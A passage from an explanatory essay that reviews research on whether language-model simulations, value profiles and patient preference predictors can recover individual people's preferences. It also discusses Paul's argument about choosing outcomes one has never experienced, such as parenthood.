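The remaining 14 points, from 71% to 85%, depend on knowing who is in the minority. Giving the model respondents' demographic details and answers to eight attitude questions didn't meaningfully help. The researchers suggest that models may not have learned how people's characteristics relate to their preferences, because much of their training text contains little information about who wrote it. Eight answers also provide far less information than a two-hour interview.

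Without personal information, GPT-5.4 predicts the same answer to a given pair for every respondent, apart from some inconsistency of its own, so the study recovers typical preferences rather than individual ones. If Ana is among the 20% who would rather have the shorter life with more friends, the model will usually be wrong about her choice, and learning more about what most people want would make it wrong more often.

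The model did well at predicting what Americans want on average. Abdel Haq and colleagues also estimated how much income each of the 28 templates was worth to people, apart from the details that varied at random. The valuations implied by GPT-5.4's immediate answers correlated closely with the human ones and were about the same size.

### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, try to describe in words what distinguishes a person. One language model takes some of a person's ratings and writes a short profile, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model is given only the profile and a new item, not the original ratings, and predicts how the person will rate the item.

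The researchers measured how much a profile improved the second model's predictions of new ratings, compared with having no information about the person, and how much giving it the ratings themselves improved them. On the four largest of their six datasets, profiles kept over 70% of the useful information. One of these four contains no individual people, since its "raters" are values, rights and duties. Profiles also gave the model more useful information than demographic facts did on every dataset that included such facts, except for a political survey in which party affiliation was very informative.

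The predictions follow from the content of the profiles. Sorensen and colleagues showed another language model two profiles and two sets of predictions for the same item. It matched them correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

But a profile may mostly describe what type of person someone is. The researchers also sorted raters into eight groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. On two of the large datasets, the political survey and one about toxic language, these shared profiles worked about as well as individual ones. Sorting raters into only two groups kept at least half of the useful information.

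A profile can predict well and still name the wrong value. Suppose Ana marks several jokes about old people as offensive. Her profile might say that she respects the elderly, when she actually dislikes jokes at anyone's expense and the sample included no jokes at anyone else's. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several underlying values could support the same ratings, and that the model may choose between them arbitrarily. They leave it to future work to ask people how well their profiles represent them. They also suggest letting people edit their profiles, which would provide the endorsement that predictive accuracy can't.

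### Telling people apart

It can be hard to predict a person's answers more accurately than by always choosing the most common answer. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* They turned answers to the World Values Survey, which covers more than 70 countries, into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave GPT-4o 200 statements that a person had endorsed and asked it to predict others. It was right 63.5% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer worldwide was right 65.0% of the time.

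A much simpler method did better than either. For each person, the researchers found the other respondents whose answers were most similar and predicted whatever most of them had said. This was right 73.7% of the time, about the same as a small language model they had trained on the survey. The similar respondents are the person's reference class, the group whose data is used to make a prediction about her. The method can distinguish Ana from the average person, but not from the people whose answers are most like hers.

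GPT-4o is now an old model, and 200 statements are fewer than some later studies used. *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset released in 2025, contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions on subjects such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Participants answered some questions twice, and their retest score was about 82%, with credit for near misses. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes ranging from attitudes to hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. They also gave a language model each person's earlier answers and had it take part in that person's place.

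With all of a person's earlier answers, more than 500 in total, the simulations scored 74.8%, only 0.2 percentage points more than with 14 demographic facts (74.6%). With no personal information, they scored 73.4%. Even random answers scored 62.9%, because this measure also gives credit for near misses.

Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers. This shows whether people who gave higher answers also had simulations that gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 with the full set of answers, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information. By this measure the extra answers do help, but the correlation is still weak.

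The two measures can disagree because one depends on how close predictions are to people's answers and the other on whether they capture differences between people. Suppose one person rates their feeling of lacking control over their life at 2 out of 7 and another rates theirs at 4. If a simulation predicts 3 for both, each prediction is off by one point. If it predicts 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the predictions correctly show which person feels less in control.

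In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulations from four existing datasets with a program that gives everyone the average answer to each question. The program scored higher in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. On questions from *Twin-2K-500*, the simulations reached 89% of the retest score and the program reached 93%.

Ahn and colleagues used questions that participants had answered twice to test whether models miss the remaining differences between people only because those differences are noise, which no model could predict. They subtracted the average answer to each question from each person's answer. About 61% of the variation in what remained was stable over roughly four weeks. A small part of this stable variation came from some people tending to give higher answers to everything. Most of it was specific to the question. For example, Ana might rate free time far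 above the average and most other things close to it.

The simulations recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it, so much of what the simulations missed was predictable. The simulations also missed some of the useful information in the records they had. An ordinary regression using the same people's records explained 15% of the variation in departures from the average, compared with 5% for the language model. However, the regression could also use other participants' answers to the target questions, which the language model did not have.

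These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose simulations scored 13.5 points above the floor. The difference may partly be because the simulations that Ahn and colleagues analysed used older, weaker models. But on data from the 19 new studies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 at predicting how people differed from the average.

The kind of question probably matters more. On ten questions about support for policies, the simulations recovered about a quarter of the stable question-specific variation. On 29 other questions, they recovered less than 1%, though people's answers were nearly as stable. Park and colleagues mostly predicted social and political attitudes, and their simulations used answers to other questions from the same survey as well as long interviews about people's lives and views. Peng and colleagues' new studies were often further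 from anything participants had said before.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report results that fit this explanation. They simulated 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 withheld questions. Their highest average correlation across people was 0.59, about three times the figure in the 19 new studies. The panel's records covered the same broad areas of life as the test, such as work and family, and some of those answers follow closely from others. Adding more information about each person improved the simulations, but by less and less.

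How far new questions are from the training questions also helps explain when fine-tuning works. In one of the datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variation in departures from the average on studies in its training data, but only 0.7% on new studies, where an untuned model explained 1.8%. The 75.2% that Park and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning is therefore a good estimate for questions that other people have already answered, but it may not carry over to questions that nobody has answered.

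Simulations can still be useful for estimating averages. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the simulated answers among respondents would leave the average unchanged but remove all information about individuals. In their tests, simulations could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from those averages.

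### People far from the average

A model that stays close to the average will be most wrong about unusual people. Peng and colleagues found that simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their simulations also tended to be less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views that were not moderate.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a related pattern across several newer models. The higher a person's own answer, the lower the simulation's answer was relative to it. Noise in people's answers makes some of this unavoidable. If Ana rates something 10 today, she may be in an unusually good mood, so a sensible prediction would be somewhat lower. But the pattern weakened when the simulations had more relevant information about the person, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

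*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can have a low average error and still be far off for some people. The study gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large reference population. But its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Most people in the sample were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that assumed everyone was open would look accurate. GPT-4 did nearly as well without reading any posts, with an error of 0.58. All the models tested are old, so the study is better evidence about how to test simulations than about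 what current ones can do.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used more recent models to predict Dutch people's later survey answers from those they gave before 2023. On the survey's core topics, GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of answers correctly without personal information and 53.1% when given a summary of the person's past answers along with the most relevant ones. The best of the three models tested reached 53.6%. The 47.8% reflects GPT-5.4's own guesses, so always giving the most common Dutch answer might have scored higher. The simulations did best for people with common patterns of answers and worst for people with rare ones.

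Richer information can reduce some of these gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, accuracy differed by 6.9 points between education groups when simulations used only demographic facts, and by 2.7 points when they used interviews and surveys. The consistency of participants' own answers differed by 3.5 points between the same groups, so the remaining gap in accuracy was no larger than expected. But the gap between people who attend religious services more often and those who attend less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9 with the richer information.

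People who know someone may notice errors that strangers miss. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), a case study of one person, judges chose between that person's real replies and simulated ones. Five strangers picked some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while seven acquaintances picked the real replies most often. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had few judges and simulated only one person. But it fits the other results, since judging whether a reply sounds like a particular person requires knowing that person.

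The errors matter most when a model's prediction is used in place of an answer the person can't give, as with an incapacitated patient. The model is more likely to be wrong about a patient whose wishes are unusual, while for a patient who wants what most people want, predicting the majority's preference would work just as well.

### Prediction, trade-offs and values

Park and colleagues' results support the first grade of recovery, which is predicting a person's answers. If Ana has talked at length about her life and views, a model can predict her answers to related questions much better than it could from her demographics alone. The evidence is much weaker that it can predict her answers to questions unlike anything she has discussed, or what she would do with real money.

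For the second grade, estimating trade-offs, the life-stories study provides good evidence about Americans as a group. To get the same evidence about Ana, a researcher would have to estimate her rate for an hour of free time from her own choices, have a simulation make the same choices, and compare the two rates. The average person's rate would set the floor for accuracy, and a second estimate from Ana a few weeks later would set the ceiling. None of these studies did this. The economic games come closest, because players trade their own money against other people's, but the simulations predicted those choices no better than the average choice did.

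The third grade is identifying the values behind the answers, which an accuracy score can't establish. A model could correctly predict that Tom and Elif both prefer the library without identifying their different reasons. A value profile at least offers an explanation that someone could test on new choices. A simulation with Ana's interview in its prompt might also produce the explanation that she keeps her evenings free because she paints. That explanation would probably be right, but only because she had told the interviewer.

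## Predicting what incapacitated patients would want

If Ana were unconscious after a stroke, doctors couldn't ask her whether she wanted to stay on a ventilator. Some people leave an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would accept. Most don't, and even a detailed directive may not cover what happens. In those cases, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, for a substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would if she could. Ana's brother may believe that life is always worth prolonging, but if Ana didn't, he should act on her view.

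A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Its supporters mostly want it to inform surrogates and doctors, not replace them. Because the patient can't correct the prediction, it matters a great deal whether it reflects her own values.

### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than those assigned by law, and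 discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tested a simple rule on scenarios involving life-saving treatment. The rule predicts that a patient will want treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. When a scenario gave no figures, the researchers judged from its wording whether the outlook was good or bad. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier.

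The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same answer, like the baseline used to judge simulations of survey respondents. So people who had known the patient for years did no better than a program that knew nothing about her. But two methods with the same score can be wrong about different patients. In one American survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicts refusal would be right about all of them and wrong about everyone else. Surrogates could also score 75% by being right about three-quarters of each group, and they would then be much better than the rule at predicting what a patient with unusual wishes would want.

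### Predicting from similar people

A more refined predictor would take into account the kind of person the patient is. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, propose building one from a large survey. Respondents would consider 10 to 20 scenarios, each describing their level of impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of the possible outcomes. They would also answer questions about themselves, so that a statistical model could estimate how characteristics such as age and religion relate to treatment choices. For example, if a 57-year-old woman with a college education had a head injury and less than a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, the model would predict her wishes from those of similar people in similar circumstances.

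It isn't clear how much the personal details would add. Rid and Wendler note that in one study, adding age, education and other characteristics to a model didn't improve its predictions. They think this was because the participants were too alike, since all were over 65 and about 90% were white. That may be right, but when Park and colleagues interviewed a much more varied sample of Americans, demographic facts also added very little to predictions of their survey answers.

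The main objection to this predictor is that it ignores the patient's own reasons. Suppose 90% of people like Ana would refuse a ventilator. That is good evidence that she would refuse, but it doesn't show why, and if she is in the other 10%, doctors who followed the prediction would be acting on values she never held. Critics argue that relying on the predictor fails to respect her as someone who used to make her own decisions, even if it is more accurate than her brother on average.

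Rid and Wendler's survey would include questions about values as well as demographics, such as whether people care more about living longer or about quality of life, and which activities they value. But someone would have to supply the same information about the unconscious patient. Relatives may not know how much she feared suffering, and they may attribute their own religious views to her, in which case the predictor would reproduce some of the errors it was supposed to avoid.

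A predictor is most useful for patients who never discussed their wishes. Rid and Wendler point out that the survey could be least informative about these patients, because people who avoid thinking about death may refuse to take part.

### Using the patient's own records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), by Brian Earp and colleagues, responds to the objection about reasons. They propose fine-tuning a language model on material specific to the patient, such as her earlier treatment decisions, emails, health records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. They argue that the model's predictions would reflect the patient's own reasons and values more directly than predictions based on similar people would.

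Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues put less weight on reasons in their later defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They doubt that understanding why a patient wants something should be a primary goal. They argue that knowing a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery helps us respect his wishes, even if we don't know his reasons.

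This is true when his preference covers the situation he is in. But it also weakens the case for personalising the predictor, because we could also learn what he wanted, but not why, from an accurate prediction based on similar people. His reasons matter more when the situation differs slightly from the one his preference covers. If he now has a 40% chance of recovery but would never recognise his family, someone has to know whether he was worried about the odds, the burden of treatment or losing his family.

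### What the tests have found

Starke and colleagues built an early prototype, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health, ageing and retirement to predict answers to one question, whether the person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added richer information about individual preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6% on people outside the training data, and all three models predicted the participants' answers more accurately than their partners did.

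The comparison with partners is fair, but it doesn't show how much the models learned about individuals. If 65% of participants wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time, and the best model would improve on that by less than six percentage points. If participants were evenly split, the improvement would be more than twenty points. The test also covers only one decision, so it can't show whether a model could apply someone's priorities to a treatment she was never asked about.

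Two studies by a team at Duke University used choices between options with varying features. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4, an old model by 2026, sample answers from 50 patients and asked it to predict other answers. The options differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. With 28 sample answers, GPT-4 predicted correctly about 70% of the time. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

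But the 50 patients were synthetic. The researchers generated their answers from the real responses of people with a history of cancer. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can pick up a pattern in artificial choices, which is a useful first step, but no real patient confirmed that the pattern represented what she wanted.

The follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, used 605 synthetic patients with more varied preferences, who chose between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a withheld choice correctly 75.5% of the time from one earlier answer and 80.0% from five. One answer is little evidence of how a person trades waiting time against years of good kidney function, so the high starting accuracy suggests that many choices were easy to predict for almost any patient. Four more answers raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points.

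NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system that learns from a person's responses to scenarios, and reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no sample size. If participants saw the system's suggestion before answering, it may have persuaded some of them to agree.

A few people can decide the result of a small test. Suppose researchers tested a personalised model on 12 patients and their surrogates, and the model matched 80% of the patients' choices while the surrogates matched 55%. If three of the surrogates had matched 20% and the other nine 67%, their average would still be about 55%, so a few surrogates who knew their patients poorly could explain much of the gap. A test this small could also miss rare failures. If the model would be badly wrong about one patient in ten, a random group of 12 would have a 28% chance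 of including no such patient.

Earp and colleagues also cite the interview study by Park and colleagues, and suggest that a predictor with about 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is measured relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers, while surrogates' 68% is the share of answers they got right. The study's simulations of its participants also predicted answers to a social survey, not decisions about treatment. The study is a reason to test personalised predictors on medical choices, but it doesn't show that they would beat surrogates by 17 points.

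### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's records include evidence of what she would want, because her family and doctors should read that evidence themselves. Without such evidence, the model relies on patterns learned from other people, which Marchegiani argues makes it unhelpful. Its prediction may also mislead the family, who will assume that it is based on the patient's own words.

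Marchegiani's main example is a woman who is unconscious after a car crash. She might survive on life support, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, during a long conversation about a right-to-die case, she had written to a close friend that she couldn't imagine anything worse than living like that. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the message also shows when she wrote it, to whom and how seriously, and training discards most of this.

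Marchegiani therefore proposes a retriever, a search tool that finds relevant passages and quotes them word for word, with their dates and sources. It would list them under headings for and against treatment, and the family would then weigh the evidence. This approach seems clearly better when one recent and considered statement settles the matter.

Evidence is often more scattered. Suppose Ana never mentioned ventilators, but her emails contain six remarks about hating to depend on other people, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse long-term ventilation as from someone who would accept it. Starting from even odds, one remark raises the probability of refusal to 60%, and six independent remarks raise it to 92%. If she wrote all six in the same bad week, they might count for little more than one. A retriever could show her brother the remarks, but he would have to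 weigh them himself.

There is some reason to think that a model could combine evidence about a patient better than a person could. Rid and Wendler cite research from many fields in which statistical predictions were as accurate as expert judgement 40% of the time and more accurate 60% of the time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tests more directly whether a model can combine one person's answers. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a respondent's decisions about allocating kidneys correctly predicted about 82% of that person's other decisions, which it had not been shown. Language models given the same 20 examples in their prompts barely improved, so whether a model combines the evidence depends on the method.

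Marchegiani would reply that a patient who can answer 20 questions could use that time to write an advance directive. That is a good reply for decisions the patient can foresee. But if the answers show how the patient trades a longer life against independence, a model could apply them to a situation the directive doesn't mention. However, the 20 kidney decisions closely resembled the ones the network had to predict. Years of emails are much messier, and nobody has shown that a model can combine them equally well.

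Combining evidence also makes it harder to separate personal information from general information, because the figure of 1.5 for each of Ana's remarks would have to come from experience of other people. Marchegiani objects to predictions based on such correlations, for example that someone who orders Chinese food and watches horror films would refuse life support. But Ana's brother also relies on what he knows about people in general when he reads her emails. The important difference is that Ana could refuse a ventilator because she hates dependence, but not because she likes horror films. A predictor that combined only evidence of her possible reasons would still be using her values.

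A retriever has to make similar judgements. Marchegiani's sample output lists the woman's registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, and a remark about the importance of her faith as evidence that she may have wanted it. Both inferences require further assumptions, but the family can at least see and reject them, which they can't do with a single prediction.

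Marchegiani's case is stronger when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the woman had spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and had often repeated its teaching. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept repeating the teaching to her family because she feared their judgement. A model trained to reproduce her writing would probably express the view she stated most often. Earp and colleagues reply to a related worry that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's data influence the model, but this adjustment wouldn't show which of her statements to believe. A system that first retrieved her messages to her friend and her family, then weighed them in light of their dates and recipients, would have a better chance of identifying her view, and her family could check its work.

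When the records contain nothing relevant, the predictor's usefulness depends on its purpose. It can't provide evidence of the patient's own values, but it might still predict her choice better than her relatives would, as the models trained on demographic facts and health records did in Switzerland. Marchegiani accepts in a note that whether a predictor can be accurate without direct evidence is an empirical question, and that outperforming surrogates would give some reason to use one. But it should also have to outperform a retriever by enough to justify the loss of transparency.

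Developers could reduce the risk of misleading families by running the model with and without the patient's records. If both versions gave a 75% chance of refusal, the records would not have changed the prediction, and the family should hear that it is about people in general. This comparison would show whether a prediction was personal, but not which message led to it. Marchegiani says current methods can't reliably identify that message.

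### What an accurate prediction is accurate about

Developers of a predictor have to decide what counts as a correct answer before they test it. Developers of a resuscitation tool, writing on a BMJ blog, asked whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's record, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on. These can differ, because a patient might have a resuscitation order only because nobody discussed it with her.

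Earp and colleagues want to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen another. Their example is a patient who would refuse medication through a drip only because of a morbid fear of needles. A predictor that recommended the drip would be right by their standard but wrong in a test that compares predictions with what people say they would choose. Training the model to score better on that test would teach it to reproduce choices caused by such fears.

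Researchers also can't easily check a prediction against the patient's own answer. She may have left no record of her views, and she can't answer while she is incapacitated. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she never will. If she recovers, her illness may have changed her, so her answer might differ from the one she would have given before. Checking only with patients who recover also leaves out everyone who doesn't.

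Researchers therefore ask competent people what they would want in imagined illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues defend this as the best test available and propose also testing predictions for people who are close to losing capacity, which would make at least some of the illnesses real. A model could predict these patients' wishes from older data, and researchers could compare the predictions with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering.

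A model can score well on the usual test by repeating people's mistakes about what they would want. Suppose that 80 out of 100 healthy people say they would refuse treatment that left them paralysed, and 20 say they would accept it. Suppose also that 40 of the 80 would want to go on living once paralysed, and that nobody else would change their mind. A model that always predicted refusal would score 80% on the test, but it would match what only 40 of the 100 would want once paralysed. Testing on more healthy people would not reveal this gap, because the same mistaken expectations would be in the answers used to train the model and in those used to score it.

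Some of the 40 people may have been wrong about what paralysis would be like, which weakens one possible defence of the test. The defence is that substituted judgment is about what the patient valued before she fell ill, so the healthy answer is the right target. That would be a good defence if the 40 people had simply acquired new values. But if Ana says she would refuse treatment because she could never paint again, and she doesn't know that some paralysed people paint with a brush held in the mouth, her answer doesn't follow from her own values. A model that predicts her answer correctly has learned what she would say, including her mistake.

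## Preferences about outcomes the respondent has never experienced

If Ana learned that some paralysed people paint with a brush held in the mouth, she could correct her answer about paralysis. But the philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014) that someone could read every book about raising children and still not know what being a parent would be like for them. If Paul is right, Ana lacked the knowledge she needed to rate life as a parent, and she based her 6 out of 10 on something else.

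### Paul's argument

Paul's simplest example is a breakfast menu in Thailand that offers pineapple and durian, which some people find repulsive and others call the king of fruits. Someone who has eaten only pineapple can't choose by asking which taste she prefers, because she doesn't know what durian tastes like. Eating durian would be epistemically transformative, meaning that it would teach her what the experience is like, which she couldn't learn any other way.

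A one-time chance to become a vampire would matter more than the choice of one breakfast. In Paul's story, all your friends have already become vampires and love it, but they tell you that a human can't understand what it is like. Becoming a vampire would also be personally transformative, because it would change your core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is transformative in both ways, since one of the most important parts of being a parent is an attachment that nobody can feel in advance.

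The argument has three premises:

1. The value of some outcomes to a person depends largely on what it is like to live through them. Paul calls this part of an outcome's value its subjective value.
2. A person can't know what living through such an outcome is like before having an experience of that kind.
3. Without knowing what it is like, she can't assess its subjective value.

Paul concludes that people can't rationally choose such outcomes by comparing what they would be like to live through. Applied to a survey, the same reasoning implies that Ana's 6 isn't based on the subjective value parenthood would have for her.

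This conclusion matters only to researchers who think such a value exists. Villiger's overview *Transformative Experience* (2024) points out that Paul treats utilities as real mental states. If utilities instead merely represent preferences, nothing is missing from Ana's ranking of parenthood. Her ranking may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what she prefers today, but not for one who wants to know how good parenthood would be for her.

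### Choosing for other reasons

People can choose an outcome for reasons that have little to do with what it will be like. As Reuter and Messerli note in *Transformative Decisions* (2018), Paul accepts that someone who has a child because she needs an heir, or more workers on the farm, avoids the problem. But Paul thinks that in wealthy Western societies most people treat the experience itself as central.

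Reuter and Messerli asked 53 people without children how they would decide whether to have one. Participants rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Imagining what parenthood would feel like averaged 7.68, below talking to a partner (8.66), costs (8.26) and fit with other life goals (7.85), although the differences among these four weren't statistically significant. Imagining the experience made up an average of 17% of each person's total ratings.

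If the unknown part of a decision has a small enough weight, it can't change the result. In one of Reuter and Messerli's examples, a woman gives 40% of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35% to costs and 25% to what parenthood would feel like. Her partner is keen and the costs favour neither option, so having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the feelings counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. The researchers repeated this calculation for each participant, using every combination in which the five considerations other than feelings could each favour either option. On average, those five were enough to determine the result in about 65% of the combinations.

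The 17% is weaker evidence than it looks. A participant who rated all six considerations equally would give each 16.7%, and could give feelings half the weight only by rating them five times as high as the average of the other five. Two of the other considerations, talking to a partner and reading about the pros and cons, are also ways to learn about parenthood, including what it feels like. Paul's broad notion of subjective value also includes how we would experience ourselves in an outcome, so someone who asks whether a child would fit in with her career may be imagining that experience.

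The calculation also limits how much feelings can matter. Villiger reports Paul's reply that the unknown value might be good or bad enough to outweigh everything a person knows. If Ana would be miserable every day for twenty years, a keen partner and plenty of money would hardly make up for it.

A better objection to the first premise is that some things are good for people however they feel. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, lists achievement, friendship and a meaningful life as candidates. Before the painter Gauguin left his family for Tahiti, he couldn't have known what life there would be like, but he could know that becoming a great artist would be better for him than remaining a mediocre one. If Ana gave parenthood a 6 because she wants to spend the next twenty years painting, her answer rests partly on something she can already assess, but if she was trying to picture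 how happy a child would make her, she was guessing. Her comment that family matters to her, but so do her evenings, fits either explanation.

### Knowing part of what it is like

The second premise treats knowing what an experience is like as all or nothing. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* (Cath 2022) distinguishes gold, silver and bronze grades of such knowledge. A soldier who has been to war has gold knowledge of what it is like, and someone who has only read about war has bronze. An ambulance officer who reads the same books has silver, because she can connect what they describe with her own memories of treating people in shock.

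Only parents can have gold knowledge of parenthood, but childless people can have the other two grades. So the argument works only if its third premise means that a person needs gold knowledge to assess an outcome's value even approximately. Cath sees no good reason to believe that this is always true.

He points out that people also use imperfect models to assess familiar experiences. Suppose Stephanie has often been on holiday to the Isle of Skye and is deciding whether to go again. Paul allows that she can decide by imagining the trip. But an imagined holiday lacks much of what a real one contains, just as picturing a friend's face is different from seeing it. If Stephanie's imperfect model is good enough, a model built from similar experiences could be too. This shows only that silver knowledge can suffice in principle, not how similar the experiences have to be.

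The philosopher Harman raised one version of this objection, arguing that looking after a much younger sister had taught her something about being a parent. According to Cath, Paul replied that this sounded like a form of parenting, so Harman had already had the experience. Cath answers that many experiences resemble parenting without being a form of it. Working as a nursery teacher is one, and it would be odd to say that a teacher learns nothing relevant from it.

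In a survey, a childless nursery teacher and someone who has never held a baby would both tick "no children", but the teacher's rating of parenthood draws on much more experience with children. A researcher who records only whether people are parents will treat the two ratings as equally well informed.

### Judging value without the experience

In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue that people can judge how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. Most people have never been tortured or spent a year in solitary confinement, yet they know that both would be terrible. What an experience is like is also separate from how good or bad it is, since two people can taste the same salt and only one of them may enjoy it.

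Dougherty and colleagues describe three sources of evidence about an unfamiliar experience. The first is the reports of people who have had it. The second is behaviour. People can tell that a dog racing along a beach and wagging its tail is enjoying itself, though no human knows what being a dog is like. The third is similar experiences. Someone who has never tried Vegemite but hates soy sauce, anchovies and all other intensely salty foods can expect to hate Vegemite too.

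Kauppinen adds that a person needs to estimate only how pleasant or unpleasant an experience will be, not know exactly what it will be like. He has little idea what durian tastes like, but he is sure that eating it won't be as bad as having a tooth pulled or as enjoyable as winning a Nobel prize. Paul rejects his assumption that pleasantness, in a broad sense, is all that makes an experience valuable. Even so, limits like Kauppinen's rule out many estimates of how good or bad an experience would be.

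Without exceptions, the third premise would also apply to far too many experiences. *Expanding transformative experience* points out that, on a minimal reading, tasting anything new is epistemically transformative. Dougherty and colleagues note that, by this argument, people couldn't rationally decide whether to accept a first date, because it could eventually lead to having a child.

In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that if everyone who has had an experience values it, someone who hasn't had it can rationally rely on that. But she objected that people vary widely in how they value experiences such as parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues answer that this is ordinary uncertainty about which of several outcomes will occur, like that of someone who looks at a grey sky and doesn't know whether she will walk home wet or dry, though she knows what each is like.

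Paul's other reply concerns Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable but decides to have one because the evidence indicates that it would maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because, in her view, Anne is ignoring her own preferences. Dougherty and colleagues think that Anne has only changed her mind about what would satisfy those preferences. They seem right, at least if the evidence is about people like Anne.

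The objections show that Ana can know something about the value of parenthood. She can be confident that it is better than torture, and she may know more from looking after other people's children. But on a scale from 0 to 10, this knowledge may not rule out any score from 3 to 9. If so, her 6 is an estimate based on descriptions and partly similar experiences, and the survey doesn't record how good that evidence was.

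### What more answers would add

A stated preference about an outcome the respondent hasn't experienced is evidence of how she evaluates a description of it. Let D be the value Ana gives to parenthood as she pictures it, and V the value it would have for her if she lived it. Each time she rates parenthood, her rating is D plus some noise. If the noise is typically 2 points, the average of a hundred independent ratings will typically miss D by only 0.2. But if D is 6 and V is 8, collecting more ratings or having Ana rate more carefully will only bring the estimate closer to 6, which is still 2 points below V.

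Other questions of this kind have the same limit. By varying the income in each option, a researcher might find that Ana would give up €4,000 a year to have a child, but that figure would reflect the value of parenthood as she imagines it. As with the healthy people imagining paralysis, neither accurate predictions nor more respondents would reveal a mistake that most childless people share. The life-stories study has this limit too, because its respondents chose between descriptions of whole lives that none of them had lived.

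People often picture the wrong period when they imagine an outcome. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) reports that when people consider how happy a blind person is, they tend to imagine becoming blind instead of being blind. Ana might likewise picture the first weeks with a newborn and forget the years with a ten-year-old. A question that described those years could change her answer and might bring D closer to V. But her answers alone couldn't show whether D had moved closer, because the new description might just as easily have replaced one mistaken picture with another.

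D is still worth measuring. Ana will decide whether to have a child partly based on it, so it helps predict what she will do. It also includes her reasons that don't depend on how parenthood feels. A researcher could separate these reasons from her expectations by asking what she expects parenthood to be like, what other reasons she has for or against it, and whether she would change her rating if her expectations turned out to be wrong.

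### How wrong people are about their future feelings

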